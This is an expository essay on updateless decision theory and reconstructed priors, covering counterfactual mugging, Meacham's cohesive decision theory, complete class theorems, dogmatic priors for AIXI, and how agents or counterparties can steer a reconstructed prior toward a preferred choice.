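# How reconstructed priors can be manipulated, by the agent who reconstructs them and by those who deal with it

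## What does it mean to act on a reconstructed prior?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. In the standard Bayesian version, the agent has a probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account. The usual rule for updating a prior is conditionalization, in which the agent drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

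Under most decision theories, an agent chooses using its current beliefs. Under a smaller group of theories, it goes back to its prior and does what it would have committed to doing before it learned certain facts. An agent that adopts such a theory late may have no record of its earlier beliefs, or may never have had a belief on the matter. It then has to work out a prior when it already knows how things turned out. This reconstructed prior is the one the agent now judges it had, or should have had, at the earlier point. The agent has some choice in how it reconstructs the prior, and both the agent and the people who deal with it can exploit that choice.

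### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people will do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay on tails, and nothing otherwise. You correctly believe all this. Do you hand over the $100?

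Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. Omega will not come back, so paying cannot help you in future dealings, and it changes nothing else in the world. You also could not commit yourself in advance, since you first heard of the game after the coin had landed. With notice, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing.

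A policy is a full plan of what to do after each possible observation. Heads leaves you nothing to decide, so only two policies matter here: pay on tails, or refuse on tails. Write p for the probability of heads. The expected value of the paying policy, in dollars, is

10,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p)

and that of the refusing policy is 0, because a refuser neither pays nor receives anything. Judge the two ex ante, from before you learned the relevant facts, and p is 1/2. Paying comes to 5,000 − 50 = 4,950, against 0. Once you have seen tails and updated, p is 0. The same expression now comes to −100, still against 0, and you keep your money. Only p has moved. Paying comes out ahead for any p above 1/101, a little under 1%.

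An updateful agent chooses the act that is best by its present beliefs, so it refuses to pay Omega, although it would have signed the contract if given an hour's notice. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses the policy that is best by its prior. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), acting as you would ideally have precommitted requires both choosing a decision rule instead of a single decision and no longer conditioning on what you have observed. The first change alone is not enough in the mugging, because if you compare rules but leave p at 0, the rule of paying on tails still has an expected value of −100.

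Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega said, "You would have received $10,000, but I found that you would refuse to pay on tails." You would then wish you were someone who pays on tails, the commenter argued, and the only way to be that person is to pay when tails comes up. Another replied that the coin has already landed tails, and unless the game is repeated, you gain nothing by paying. Both calculate correctly but disagree about which p belongs in the formula. Pointing out that the coin has landed can't settle this, because both already know it.

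*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent card game that doesn't need an all-knowing being. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then estimates how likely it is that the card is high. The higher his estimate, the more Alice pays. If she shows a low card, she pays nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she pays $1 whenever she draws a high one, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, she pays only 25 cents per game, but she has to stick to this policy even when the card is low.

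### Coming to it late

An agent that had been updateless from its first day could store its prior and look it up. Readers of Nesov's problem have no stored prior to consult, because they learn about the game, the coin and the result all at once. They never held a 50–50 belief about this particular coin, so they have to reconstruct the view from before the toss using Omega's story.

Theorists do the same thing when they write the problem down. Abram Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) that Omega announces tails in the usual telling, so to get an updateless answer, one has to extrapolate to a prior in which heads and tails are equally likely. Demski thinks this extrapolation is extremely important. It matters because it determines the answer and happens before anyone applies the theory.

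In another essay, *coherent care*, Demski counts this as a real drawback of the updateless approach. Updateful theories need only the agent's present state of mind and the acts open to it. An updateless theory also needs a prior, which the agent's own procedure has to supply because a decision problem does not come with one. The drawback is minor for the idealised agents of Bayesian theory, which have a prior by definition, but it looks serious for an agent whose basic concepts have changed. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?* (2021), suspects that attractive decision theories need something like the policy you would have committed to from a position that "forgets" what you now know, but finds it "extremely unclear" which position that should be.

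The agent's present beliefs do not fix a unique earlier prior, so the agent also needs a reconstruction rule, which is a procedure for getting from its present state of mind to a reconstructed prior. Two agents with the same evidence and the same present beliefs can follow different rules, and then one may pay Omega while the other refuses.

### Meacham's two formulas

Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) gives two versions of a theory of this kind, one for an agent that knows its initial credences (its first degrees of belief) and one for an agent that has to guess them.

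Meacham was answering Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster only because they cannot bind themselves, or irrevocably commit, to a course of action. In one case, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many, ever smaller pieces. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many she loses Eden, a loss ten times as great as the value of the whole apple. Arntzenius and colleagues concluded that the theory was not at fault. Meacham replied that agents who cannot bind themselves can still avoid such disasters by following a decision rule under which they perform the acts they would have wanted to bind themselves to.

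A "comprehensive strategy", in Meacham's terms, is a function from every decision problem to one of the acts available in it, where a decision problem consists of the agent's credences at the time, its utilities and its options. It is a policy under another name. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) · iu(wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are the ways the world might be, iu is the agent's initial utility function and ic is its initial credence function. The term ic(wᵢ : S) is the initial credence in wᵢ on the supposition that the agent follows S. Reading that supposition as ordinary conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, and reading it causally gives a causal version. Cohesive decision theory requires the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to the agent's present situation. With the evidential version and an ic that gives Omega's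 coin even odds, this is the same calculation that produced 4,950.

The agent's act can still depend on what it has learned, because a strategy can assign one act to someone who has seen tails and another to someone who has seen heads. What the agent has learned does not affect which strategy scores highest.

An agent that does not know its own ic cannot use this formula as it stands. Meacham's second version needs only what the agent has to hand:

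CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) · u(wⱼ)

Here the icᵢ are the credence functions that the agent might have started with, cr(icᵢ) is its present credence that it started with icᵢ, and u is its present utility function. The inner sum scores the strategy using one icᵢ, and the outer sum averages those scores, weighted by cr(icᵢ).

Suppose you are unsure whether you began with even odds on Omega's coin or began certain of tails. Paying has an expected value of 4,950 under the first prior and −100 under the second. If q is your present credence that you began with the first, paying is worth 4,950q − 100(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 2/101, or about 2%. So you pay unless you are at least about 98% sure that you began certain of tails.

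Those outer weights are vulnerable to manipulation. An agent that uses the second formula is updateless about the coin but still updates on evidence about its own past. It forms cr after seeing tails, and anything that changes cr, such as a recovered memory or someone's clever argument, can change its decision.

An agent should stay open to correction about its prior, even though this openness also lets other people manipulate it. Demski imagines designers who have the right utility function for an AI system and want to give it humanity's own prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. If the system treats the two as equally likely and never revises that, it might do something catastrophic according to the correct prior. It should instead find out which is correct and act on that. Demski argues that people are in the same position with respect to their own priors.

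The change from iu to u also affects what an agent does. An agent that once cared about everybody's happiness and now cares only about money would promote happiness under the first formula and make money under the second.

Several people objected to Meacham that no one should do what seemed reasonable by their initial credences when they could do what seems reasonable now. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes the theory it is meant to support. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable by its current credences. The choice between the theories then depends on how intuitive their verdicts are, and Meacham concedes that some of cohesive decision theory's are awkward. In one case, the agent can see a million dollars in one open box and a thousand in another. Under the evidential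 version of the theory, it should leave the thousand, because the predictor fills the first box only for people who would do so. In another case, an alcoholic likes the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under the theory she should go, since the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

Meacham's dilemma deflects the charge of irrationality, but it gives a doubter little reason to change their mind. It also assumes there is a definite initial credence function (ic) to act on.

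### Whose initial credences?

Meacham offers three readings of ic. The simplest is the agent's first actual credence function, the one it had when it began to have beliefs. Meacham finds this uncomfortable, since it seems arbitrary to privilege the first credences over the last. An agent may also start out knowing what it is supposed to set aside. If its initial credences already include the contents of the two boxes, then even an evidential agent that can bind itself takes both boxes and ends up poor.

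An agent's first credences can also be irrational. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, considers rules that replace them with the nearest rational ones. Sometimes several are equally near, and one natural formulation of such a rule then lets the agent use one today and another tomorrow. An agent with $100 at stake could exploit this by switching between them.

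Meacham finds it more attractive to take ic as the agent's ur-prior, the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. If objective Bayesians are right that there is one ur-prior for everybody, a reconstruction has a right answer, however hard it is to find. Meacham also sketches a global version of the theory, in which a single strategy covers every possible agent, and uses the objective ur-prior there to avoid picking one person's prior. But the agent still has to weight the candidates for that objective ur-prior by its present credences, so the reconstruction remains vulnerable to manipulation.

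Subjective Bayesians let different agents have different ur-priors, so they need to explain what makes an ur-prior a particular agent's own. Meacham examines one answer, that the ur-prior represents the agent's evidential standards, roughly how it thinks evidence bears on hypotheses. These standards can change without new evidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is simpler and the other more unified. Somebody who comes to care more about unification may reasonably shift credence from the simpler theory to the more unified one. If the ur-prior represents the agent's standards, it changes with them, and an agent that reconstructs it today will use today's standards.

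A reconstructed prior can differ from what one would have believed without the evidence. Meacham notes that the latter seems underdetermined, because there are several ways to evaluate the counterfactual, and some natural ways go wrong. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, an author knows that her work is popular and takes popularity as a sign of importance. If she had not known that her work was popular, she would not have thought popularity a sign of importance, so the counterfactual removes her present view of what the evidence shows along with the evidence itself.

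On the third reading, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to Meacham, ic is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. This removes the agent's quirks, but somebody has to specify the ideal subject and how much of "the agent's situation" that subject starts out knowing. If the situation includes a coin that has already landed tails, and the ideal subject knows it, that subject refuses Omega.

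### What a reconstruction has to settle

On any of these readings, the agent has to make some choices before it has a prior it can calculate with.

An agent acting on a reconstructed prior has to choose a date for time 0, the point whose state of knowledge it uses to judge policies. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses the term for the standpoint from which an agent decides to go updateless. For someone who adopts the theory late, the choice of date can change the decision. Someone who adopts it a minute after seeing tails, and sets time 0 at that moment, has a prior in which p, the probability of heads, is 0, and keeps the $100. If the same person sets time 0 two minutes earlier, before the toss, they pay.

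The agent has to decide which knowledge to set aside, and choosing a date is not enough to settle that. In a variant that Demski discusses, Omega uses a digit of the binary expansion of π instead of a coin. The digit is the same at every date, so no choice of time 0 makes it a matter of chance. The agent has to set aside some of its mathematical knowledge, and *coherent care* leaves open which mathematical truths a prior should contain. The coin case also requires such a choice. To get 4,950, you keep your knowledge that you are dealing with Omega and drop your knowledge of the toss. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* saw no reason to treat the two differently. If you drop both, the commenter argued, you also have to consider other beings, such as "Nomega", which rewards people who would have refused Omega, and if you keep both, paying just loses you money.

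An agent reconstructing a prior must also decide which possibilities to include. Updateless decision theory, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, and real agents think of new ones over time. Meacham describes a person with credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.6 in another who then hears of a third, incompatible with both. Conditionalization keeps the third theory at 0 permanently, however plausible it is, because the first two already had all the probability. Thinking of a new possibility, as opposed to learning that a known one is true, is called awareness growth. After it, the agent needs a prior over a longer list of possibilities, and has to judge whether the new one belongs in a prior reconstructed for a time before the agent had thought of it. Macé and colleagues call an agent open-minded if it revises its prior in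 such cases.

Finally, the agent has to assign weights to the hypotheses. Even 50–50 odds on a coin are less straightforward than they look. In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so that it was going to land tails in practically every version of the world. The even odds then describe what somebody who had not seen the coin land would have had reason to expect, rather than a property of the coin. Demski argues that this requires a standard for priors that goes beyond accuracy. Macé and colleagues mention the familiar candidates, including equal weight for every hypothesis and extra weight for simple or natural ones, and leave the choice open.

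A late convert makes these choices when it already knows the result and has money at stake. It may settle on a self-serving prior, which is a reconstructed prior that it chooses because the prior supports the act or claim that benefits it in its actual situation. After tails, any prior that gives heads a probability below 1/101 supports refusing to pay. A counterparty could also manipulate the prior. A counterparty is anyone who gains or loses by what the agent does and can influence what it sees or hears. Omega is a counterparty, but Nesov stipulated that it is honest. A stranger who had tossed no coin would have a strong incentive to claim they had tossed a fair one.

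## How far can the choice of prior change what the agent should do?

In counterfactual mugging, the break-even prior for heads is 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that starts from a fair coin has to cut the odds on heads a hundredfold before the advice changes, and it would have trouble defending such a low prior for a coin that an honest being has called fair. The agent needs much less distortion if Omega is less generous. If Omega asks for c dollars and would have paid R, paying is worth Rp − c(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of heads, so the break-even prior is c/(R + c). A $150 prize for a $100 payment makes the break-even prior 40%.

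A single judgement about p can also determine any number of payments. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns every week with the same demand about the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. In week 100 the prior for that toss is still 50–50, so an updateless agent that has already paid $9,900 pays again. An agent that reconstructs p as 0.9% never pays.

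### Nomega

An agent that wants to keep its money doesn't have to argue about the coin. It can add a hypothesis instead. Nomega, the being that one of Nesov's commenters brought up, pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. It asks for nothing. One defender of refusing gave Nomega a prior probability of one half and split the rest evenly between the two ways Omega's coin could land:

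| World | Prior | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −100 | 0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Expected value | | 2,475 | 5,000 |

Refusing is now the better choice, although the agent is still updateless and still gives the coin even odds. When Omega announces tails, the agent can tell that it is in neither Nomega's world nor the heads world. It can't ignore Nomega's world for that reason and still count the heads world, as the argument for paying requires.

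If Nomega's prior probability is n, paying is worth 4,950(1 − n) and refusing is worth 10,000n, so the advice changes from paying to refusing when n passes 4,950/14,950, or about 33%. The table leaves out the ordinary worlds in which neither being exists and the two policies do equally well. With those included, 33% is only Nomega's share of the probability that the two beings have between them. If the agent gives Omega a probability of one in a billion, Nomega needs only about half that. As one commenter pointed out, the less probable a decision problem is to begin with, the more likely it is that something else in the prior outweighs it. A bigger reward from Nomega also reduces the share it needs, to about 0.5% if it pays $1 million.

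One reply is that such beings cancel out, because for every being that rewards refusers there could be an opposite that rewards payers by the same amount, and you may have no reason to think either more likely. Omega is supposed to be an exception because its opposite would be a liar, which makes Omega's speech and then rewards the people who refuse, and the problem stipulates that Omega is honest. But once honesty affects the probabilities, other pairs become unequal too, because some of them also consist of an honest being and a liar. The commenter who proposed the cancelling argument admitted to having no proof that tiny imbalances are harmless when the stakes are high, and in fact they can change the decision. With $1 million on each side, refusing is the better choice if Nomega is more likely than its opposite by half a percentage point.

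Other commenters would give Nomega less weight because it takes longer to describe. Its description has to include Omega, since Nomega reacts to how you would treat Omega. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. At equal stakes, two extra bits are enough to make paying the better policy again, and one commenter suggested a hundred. This is the best of the replies because its reason for the weights doesn't depend on which answer they lead to. But it requires choosing a language for the descriptions, and a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another.

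An updateless agent can't favour Omega on the grounds that Omega has appeared and Nomega hasn't, though some people would. Using that reason would be updating, and if the agent may update on Omega's arrival, it may as well update on the coin and keep the money. Even proof from Omega that Nomega does not exist wouldn't help, because the agent would need proof that Nomega had deserved little weight all along.

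Nesov objected that the Nomega argument lets you justify any answer by adding a suitable being, such as one that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega. If that were allowed, none of the standard thought experiments would have a solution, so Nesov would exclude such beings unless the problem mentions them. That is a sensible convention for thought experiments, but an agent that actually meets Omega can't be sure its list of worlds is complete. Another forum member reported that Nesov had admitted to not knowing what to do in real life, where nobody knows whether Omegas outnumber Nomegas.

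Nesov also conceded that the theory gives no reason to set aside the toss but keep the knowledge of Omega. An updateless theory aims to set aside everything, and keeping the knowledge of Omega just leaves a solvable problem. An agent can therefore follow the theory by setting aside only the toss and paying, or by setting aside both, finding Nomega in its prior and refusing.

### Which policies can some prior support?

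If a problem has finitely many possible worlds, every undominated policy is optimal under some prior, so an agent that could pick any prior could justify any of these policies. A policy is undominated if no other policy, and no mixture of policies, does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. An agent follows a mixture when it chooses between policies at random, for example by tossing a coin. This result is one of the complete class theorems, which go back to work that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1950. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) give a modern proof in *Bayes with No Shame*, and Demski explains the idea to decision theorists in *Complete Class* (2018).

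Demski's example has two worlds. One policy pays 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, written (1, 10). Another pays (10, 1), and a third pays (2, 2). Neither of the first two dominates (2, 2), because each pays less than it in one world. Yet no prior makes (2, 2) the best choice. If w is the probability of the first world, the other two policies are worth 10 − 9w and 1 + 9w, and at least one of those is always 5.5 or more. The theorem doesn't apply to (2, 2) because a mixture of the other two policies dominates it. A fair coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world.

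If the third policy's payoffs are changed to (7, 7), no mixture dominates it, so some prior must support it. We can find one by plotting each policy as a point, with its payoff in the first world on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the second on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill in the space between the points and make a shape with no dents. Any payoffs that would dominate (7, 7) lie above it, to its right, or both, and the shape doesn't extend into that region. We can therefore draw a straight line through (7, 7) that separates the shape from the region. The slope of the line gives the prior. A line that drops one unit for every unit across gives equal weights, under which (7, 7) scores 7 and the other two policies each score 5.5. Other lines also work, and w can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

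In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, while one that refuses gets nothing either way. Neither policy dominates, so each is optimal under some priors. Paying is better if heads has a probability above 1/101, and refusing is better if it is below that. The agent can't defend plain waste, such as giving Omega $200 when it asks for $100, except that this ties for best under a prior in which tails has probability 0.

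The theorem guarantees that a supporting prior exists, but that prior may be absurd. The theorem also applies to only one problem at a time. Polson and Zantedeschi note that each rule in a sequence can be undominated while no single prior supports the whole sequence. An agent that reconstructs a new prior for every problem might therefore be able to defend each of its choices separately but not all of them together.

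Sometimes the only prior that makes an undominated choice optimal assigns zero probability to a possible world. Suppose you forecast the chance of heads as any number from 0 to 1, and your penalty is the square of your error. Forecasting 0 is undominated, because no other forecast does as well when the coin lands tails, but it is optimal only if you are certain of tails.

With infinitely many worlds, the theorem needs further conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) notes that in many more general cases, undominated rules are only limits of rules that are optimal under a prior. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) shows that undominated rules are themselves optimal under a prior if the prior can include infinitesimal weights, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

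### Priors that evidence cannot correct

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a broad prior and plenty of evidence can fail to make up for a bad start, even for an agent that updates on everything it sees. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which conditionalizes on its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate. There are many universal priors, because an environment's weight depends on the length of its description, which varies with the programming language.

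For any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior predicts for as long as AIXI follows the policy. After the first departure, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then build a new universal prior by combining this environment with the original prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. As long as AIXI follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can shift weight from one to the other.

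With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that departing from the policy leads to hell. Its expected reward from departing is then below 0.01, so it keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a point for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI keeps to the policy and goes on scoring 1/3, although random guessing would score 1/2. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reaches the same result by another construction, in which every environment has a twin that punishes departures.

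If the agent cares only about a finite stretch of time, any policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy is dominated once the list of worlds includes every computable environment. For any policy and any rival that might dominate it, some environment rewards the policy forever and traps the rival in a state with no reward. Dominance was the only limit the finite theorem placed on which policies an agent could defend, and a rich enough list of worlds removes that limit.

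These results also weaken the argument from simplicity against Nomega. Requiring short translation programs between the chosen language and some ordinary reference language would not reliably exclude eccentric languages, because a language with a dogmatic prior can meet that requirement. At ε = 0.01, a program in the reference language needs at most 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and translating in the other direction also adds few bits if the policy is simple. As Leike and Hutter point out, the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference language.

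Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, and they don't claim that every Bayesian agent gets stuck. The threat of hell doesn't affect an agent that looks only one step ahead, and such an agent succeeds at predicting sequences. Extra exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its present credences and acts for a time as if it were true. But one agent that Leike and Hutter discuss escapes its prior only by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. And exploration can't help someone reconstructing a prior for Omega's coin, since nothing they try now will show them what would have happened on heads.

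### Lizard World

AIXI is updateful, so updateless theories aren't the only ones that depend heavily on the prior, but Demski thinks they depend on it more. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives you a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward you if your policy is to behave that way. With this prior, an updateless agent on Earth refuses Omega if the lizards would pay more than $4,950. Even years of evidence that it lives on Earth wouldn't make it accept, because it chooses its policy by the prior, which the evidence doesn't change.

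The calculation is the same as for Nomega, but the lizards can affect the decision without anyone mentioning them. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior already contains many strange worlds, some of which reward strange policies. When theorists say that an updateless agent pays Omega, they assume that nothing else in its prior sways the decision. Demski finds that implausible for a prior broad enough to learn with.

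A reader objected that worlds which punish a policy might balance those that reward it. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the problem, but still expected that other possible worlds will often influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world, unless somebody designs the prior to prevent this. Another commenter, discussing Nomega, had also concluded that an updateless agent might do almost anything, depending on its prior, and that the prior matters much more to it than to an updateful agent.

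Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that the problem was unique to it. An updateful Bayesian might start out confident that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples for life. Dai asked how this differs in principle from the lizards, and why a reasonable prior wouldn't give such gods a low probability.

Demski replied that there are more ways to correct an updateful agent than an updateless one. Evidence can lower the probability of the apple hypothesis, a simplicity prior can count against it, and people can tell the agent that its estimates of value are wrong. An updateless agent uses only the lizards' prior weight, which neither evidence nor feedback reduces. A simplicity prior may not exclude the lizards either, because lizards who reward behaviour across many worlds can be described without singling out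 Earth.

Dai's example is stronger than that reply suggests. A God who acts only after death leaves no evidence in life, and Leike and Hutter's hell leaves none as long as the agent obeys, so updating doesn't help against either. But an updateful agent can be swayed only by hypotheses that fit what it has seen. An updateless agent can also be swayed by hypotheses that its evidence has ruled out, so Demski is right that it depends more on its prior. A reasonable prior might well deal with both the God and the lizards, as Dai says, but an agent that has to reconstruct its prior must first work out which prior is reasonable.

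Demski's later essay *Geometric UDT* (2025) has an example in which the evidence is perfect but the prior still determines what the agent should do. People are about to build a superintelligent machine. They know that human beings ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, and they give the two even odds. The machine will be able to tell which within three seconds of being switched on. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows scores 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies scores 90, because puppies are harder to make. The best policy is to find out which one people value and then make it, which scores 95 on average. Always making rainbows averages 50, and always making puppies averages 45.

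Now suppose that people's values also cover the other possible world, so that people who value puppies want them made even in the world where people value rainbows. Always making rainbows is now worth 100, always making puppies is worth 90, and first finding out what people value is still worth 95. An updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

If r is the prior probability that people value rainbows, then always making rainbows is worth 200r, always making puppies is worth 180(1 − r), and finding out first is worth the average of the two, so it is never better than both. The best policy therefore switches from rainbows to puppies when r falls below 9/19, about 47%. If the designers had set r three percentage points lower, the machine would have filled the universe with puppies, whatever it observed.

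One reader argued that the machine was right to make rainbows, because if both sets of values care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world you are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds are the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and the odds only express their uncertainty about them, Demski thinks the machine should act on the true values.

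## How might an agent pick a prior that suits its position, and what does it lose?

An agent that has just heard "tails" and wants to keep its $100 needs a prior under which refusing is the better choice. It can get one without inventing it outright, because reconstructing a prior takes several judgements and the agent can make each of them with that result in mind.

### Routes to a self-serving prior

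The simplest way for an agent to pick a prior that suits it is to set time 0 after the bad news. It might give the principled-sounding reason that it first heard of the game after the coin had landed, and so can't be bound by a commitment it never had a chance to make. But an agent that resets time 0 whenever the news favours doing so can lose a lot.

Meacham discusses a betting case, due to Arntzenius, in which an agent's expected winnings depend on when it sets time 0. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet it is about to place. After either announcement, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, because it wins $2 instead of $1 or loses $1 instead of $2. An evidential agent that sets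 time 0 after each announcement therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. If it sets time 0 before the first announcement, it bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

People also disagree about how far back to look when judging what is fair. Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) found in a two-stage bargaining experiment that a shared history can trigger self-serving beliefs about fairness in a later dispute if it leaves one partner richer than the other. The richer partner has a reason to treat present holdings as the starting point, while the poorer one has a reason to go back further.

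An agent can also leave the date unchanged and choose what it sets aside. Suppose the predictor's two boxes are open and the agent sees the million in the first. It could classify the contents of the boxes as background knowledge, which it keeps, rather than as news, which it sets aside. Its prior then supports taking both boxes. But a good predictor foresees this classification too, so an agent disposed to make it will usually find the first box empty.

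A third route is to change the list of hypotheses, either by adding one, such as Nomega, or by dropping one. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to Omega, to Nomega and to Nomega's opposite, which pays $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. Paying is then worth about $4,983 and refusing about $3,333. The opposite may well be far-fetched, but so is Nomega. If the agent drops only the opposite on those grounds and splits the weight equally between Omega and Nomega, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000.

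The agent can get the same effect by switching the principle it uses to set the weights. With only Omega and Nomega on the list, equal weights favour refusing, but a simplicity prior favours paying if Nomega takes even two more bits to describe. Both principles have serious defenders, so an agent that uses whichever one suits its position can always give a respectable reason for its choice.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis which suggests that people choose principles of fair pay that suit their position. One person had worked for seven hours and received $25, and another had worked for ten. Participants who took the part of the ten-hour worker thought they deserved $35.24 on average. When the other person had worked for ten hours, they thought $30.29 was fair. The same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker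 $35.71, and equal pay would give $25. On average, participants stayed close to the hourly rate when it favoured them and moved about halfway towards equal pay when it didn't.

Finally, an agent that uses Meacham's second formula can keep its principles and its list of hypotheses but misremember what it used to believe. At Omega's usual stakes, it would need a large error to justify refusing to pay. If Omega offers only $150 for $100, a much smaller error will do, and a vague memory of never having trusted strangers' coins could be enough. Paying has an expected value of $25 if the agent began with even odds and −$100 if it began certain of tails, so the agent refuses once its confidence that it began with even odds falls below 80%.

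An agent might take any of these routes knowingly. It would start from the act it wants to take, work out which priors support that act, and choose the one that is easiest to defend. Such an agent knows which prior it would otherwise have given, so it could stop if it decided to be honest.

Motivated reasoning is harder to stop, because the agent doesn't notice it. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes it as a tendency to reason towards a favoured conclusion by attending to only some of the available information. Landeo cites the psychologist Ziva Kunda, on whose account people reach the conclusions they want by ordinary cognitive processes, but motivation affects which processes they use. The argument need not contain anything false. An agent that thinks of three good reasons to doubt Omega's coin and never looks for reasons to trust it will sincerely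 report that its prior for heads was low.

Omega pays on heads only if it predicts that the agent would pay on tails. An agent that picks a prior to suit its position would refuse to pay on tails, whether it is scheming or has sincerely deceived itself, so Omega pays it nothing on heads.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In the original mugging, an agent that picks a self-serving prior after the coin lands tails keeps its $100. It would have lost out only if the coin had landed heads, so it could reasonably ask what it has lost. A symmetrical version of the problem makes the loss clearer. According to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, Chris Leong and a user called cousin_it came up with this version independently.

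Omega tosses a coin and tells you how it landed. If it landed heads, Omega asks you for $100, and then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If it landed tails, Omega asks you for $100, and then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You can therefore collect in either world, but what you collect depends on what you would have done in the other one. There are four policies:

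| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay on tails only | 10,000 | −100 |
| Pay on heads only | −100 | 10,000 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

Write h for the prior probability of heads. Always paying is worth 9,900 whatever h is. Paying on tails only is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

which is more than 9,900 when h is above 100/101, or about 99%. By the same calculation, paying on heads only is best when h is below 1/101. For any h in between, the agent should always pay. Never paying is not best for any h, because always paying does better in both worlds.

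Suppose an agent wants to keep its $100 and reconstructs its prior after it hears the result. After heads, it picks a prior that gives heads a 99.5% chance. The best policy under that prior is to pay only on tails, so the agent refuses. After tails, it would have picked a prior that gives heads a 0.5% chance, under which the best policy is to pay only on heads, and it would have refused then too. Each policy is optimal under the prior the agent picked, but the agent carries out only the half that tells it to refuse. Its actual policy is never to pay, so it gets nothing however the coin lands, and it would have had $9,900 if it had always paid.

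The agent also misjudges what it will receive. When it refuses after heads, it expects $10,000 under its plan because it assumes it would have paid on tails, but Omega knows it would not have.

Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending, from a given standpoint, if the strategies its followers carry out are among the best by the rule's own ranking. Picking a new prior after every result is not self-recommending from the standpoint before the toss, with h at 1/2. An agent that follows this rule ranks always paying first and never paying last at that point, but it then never pays.

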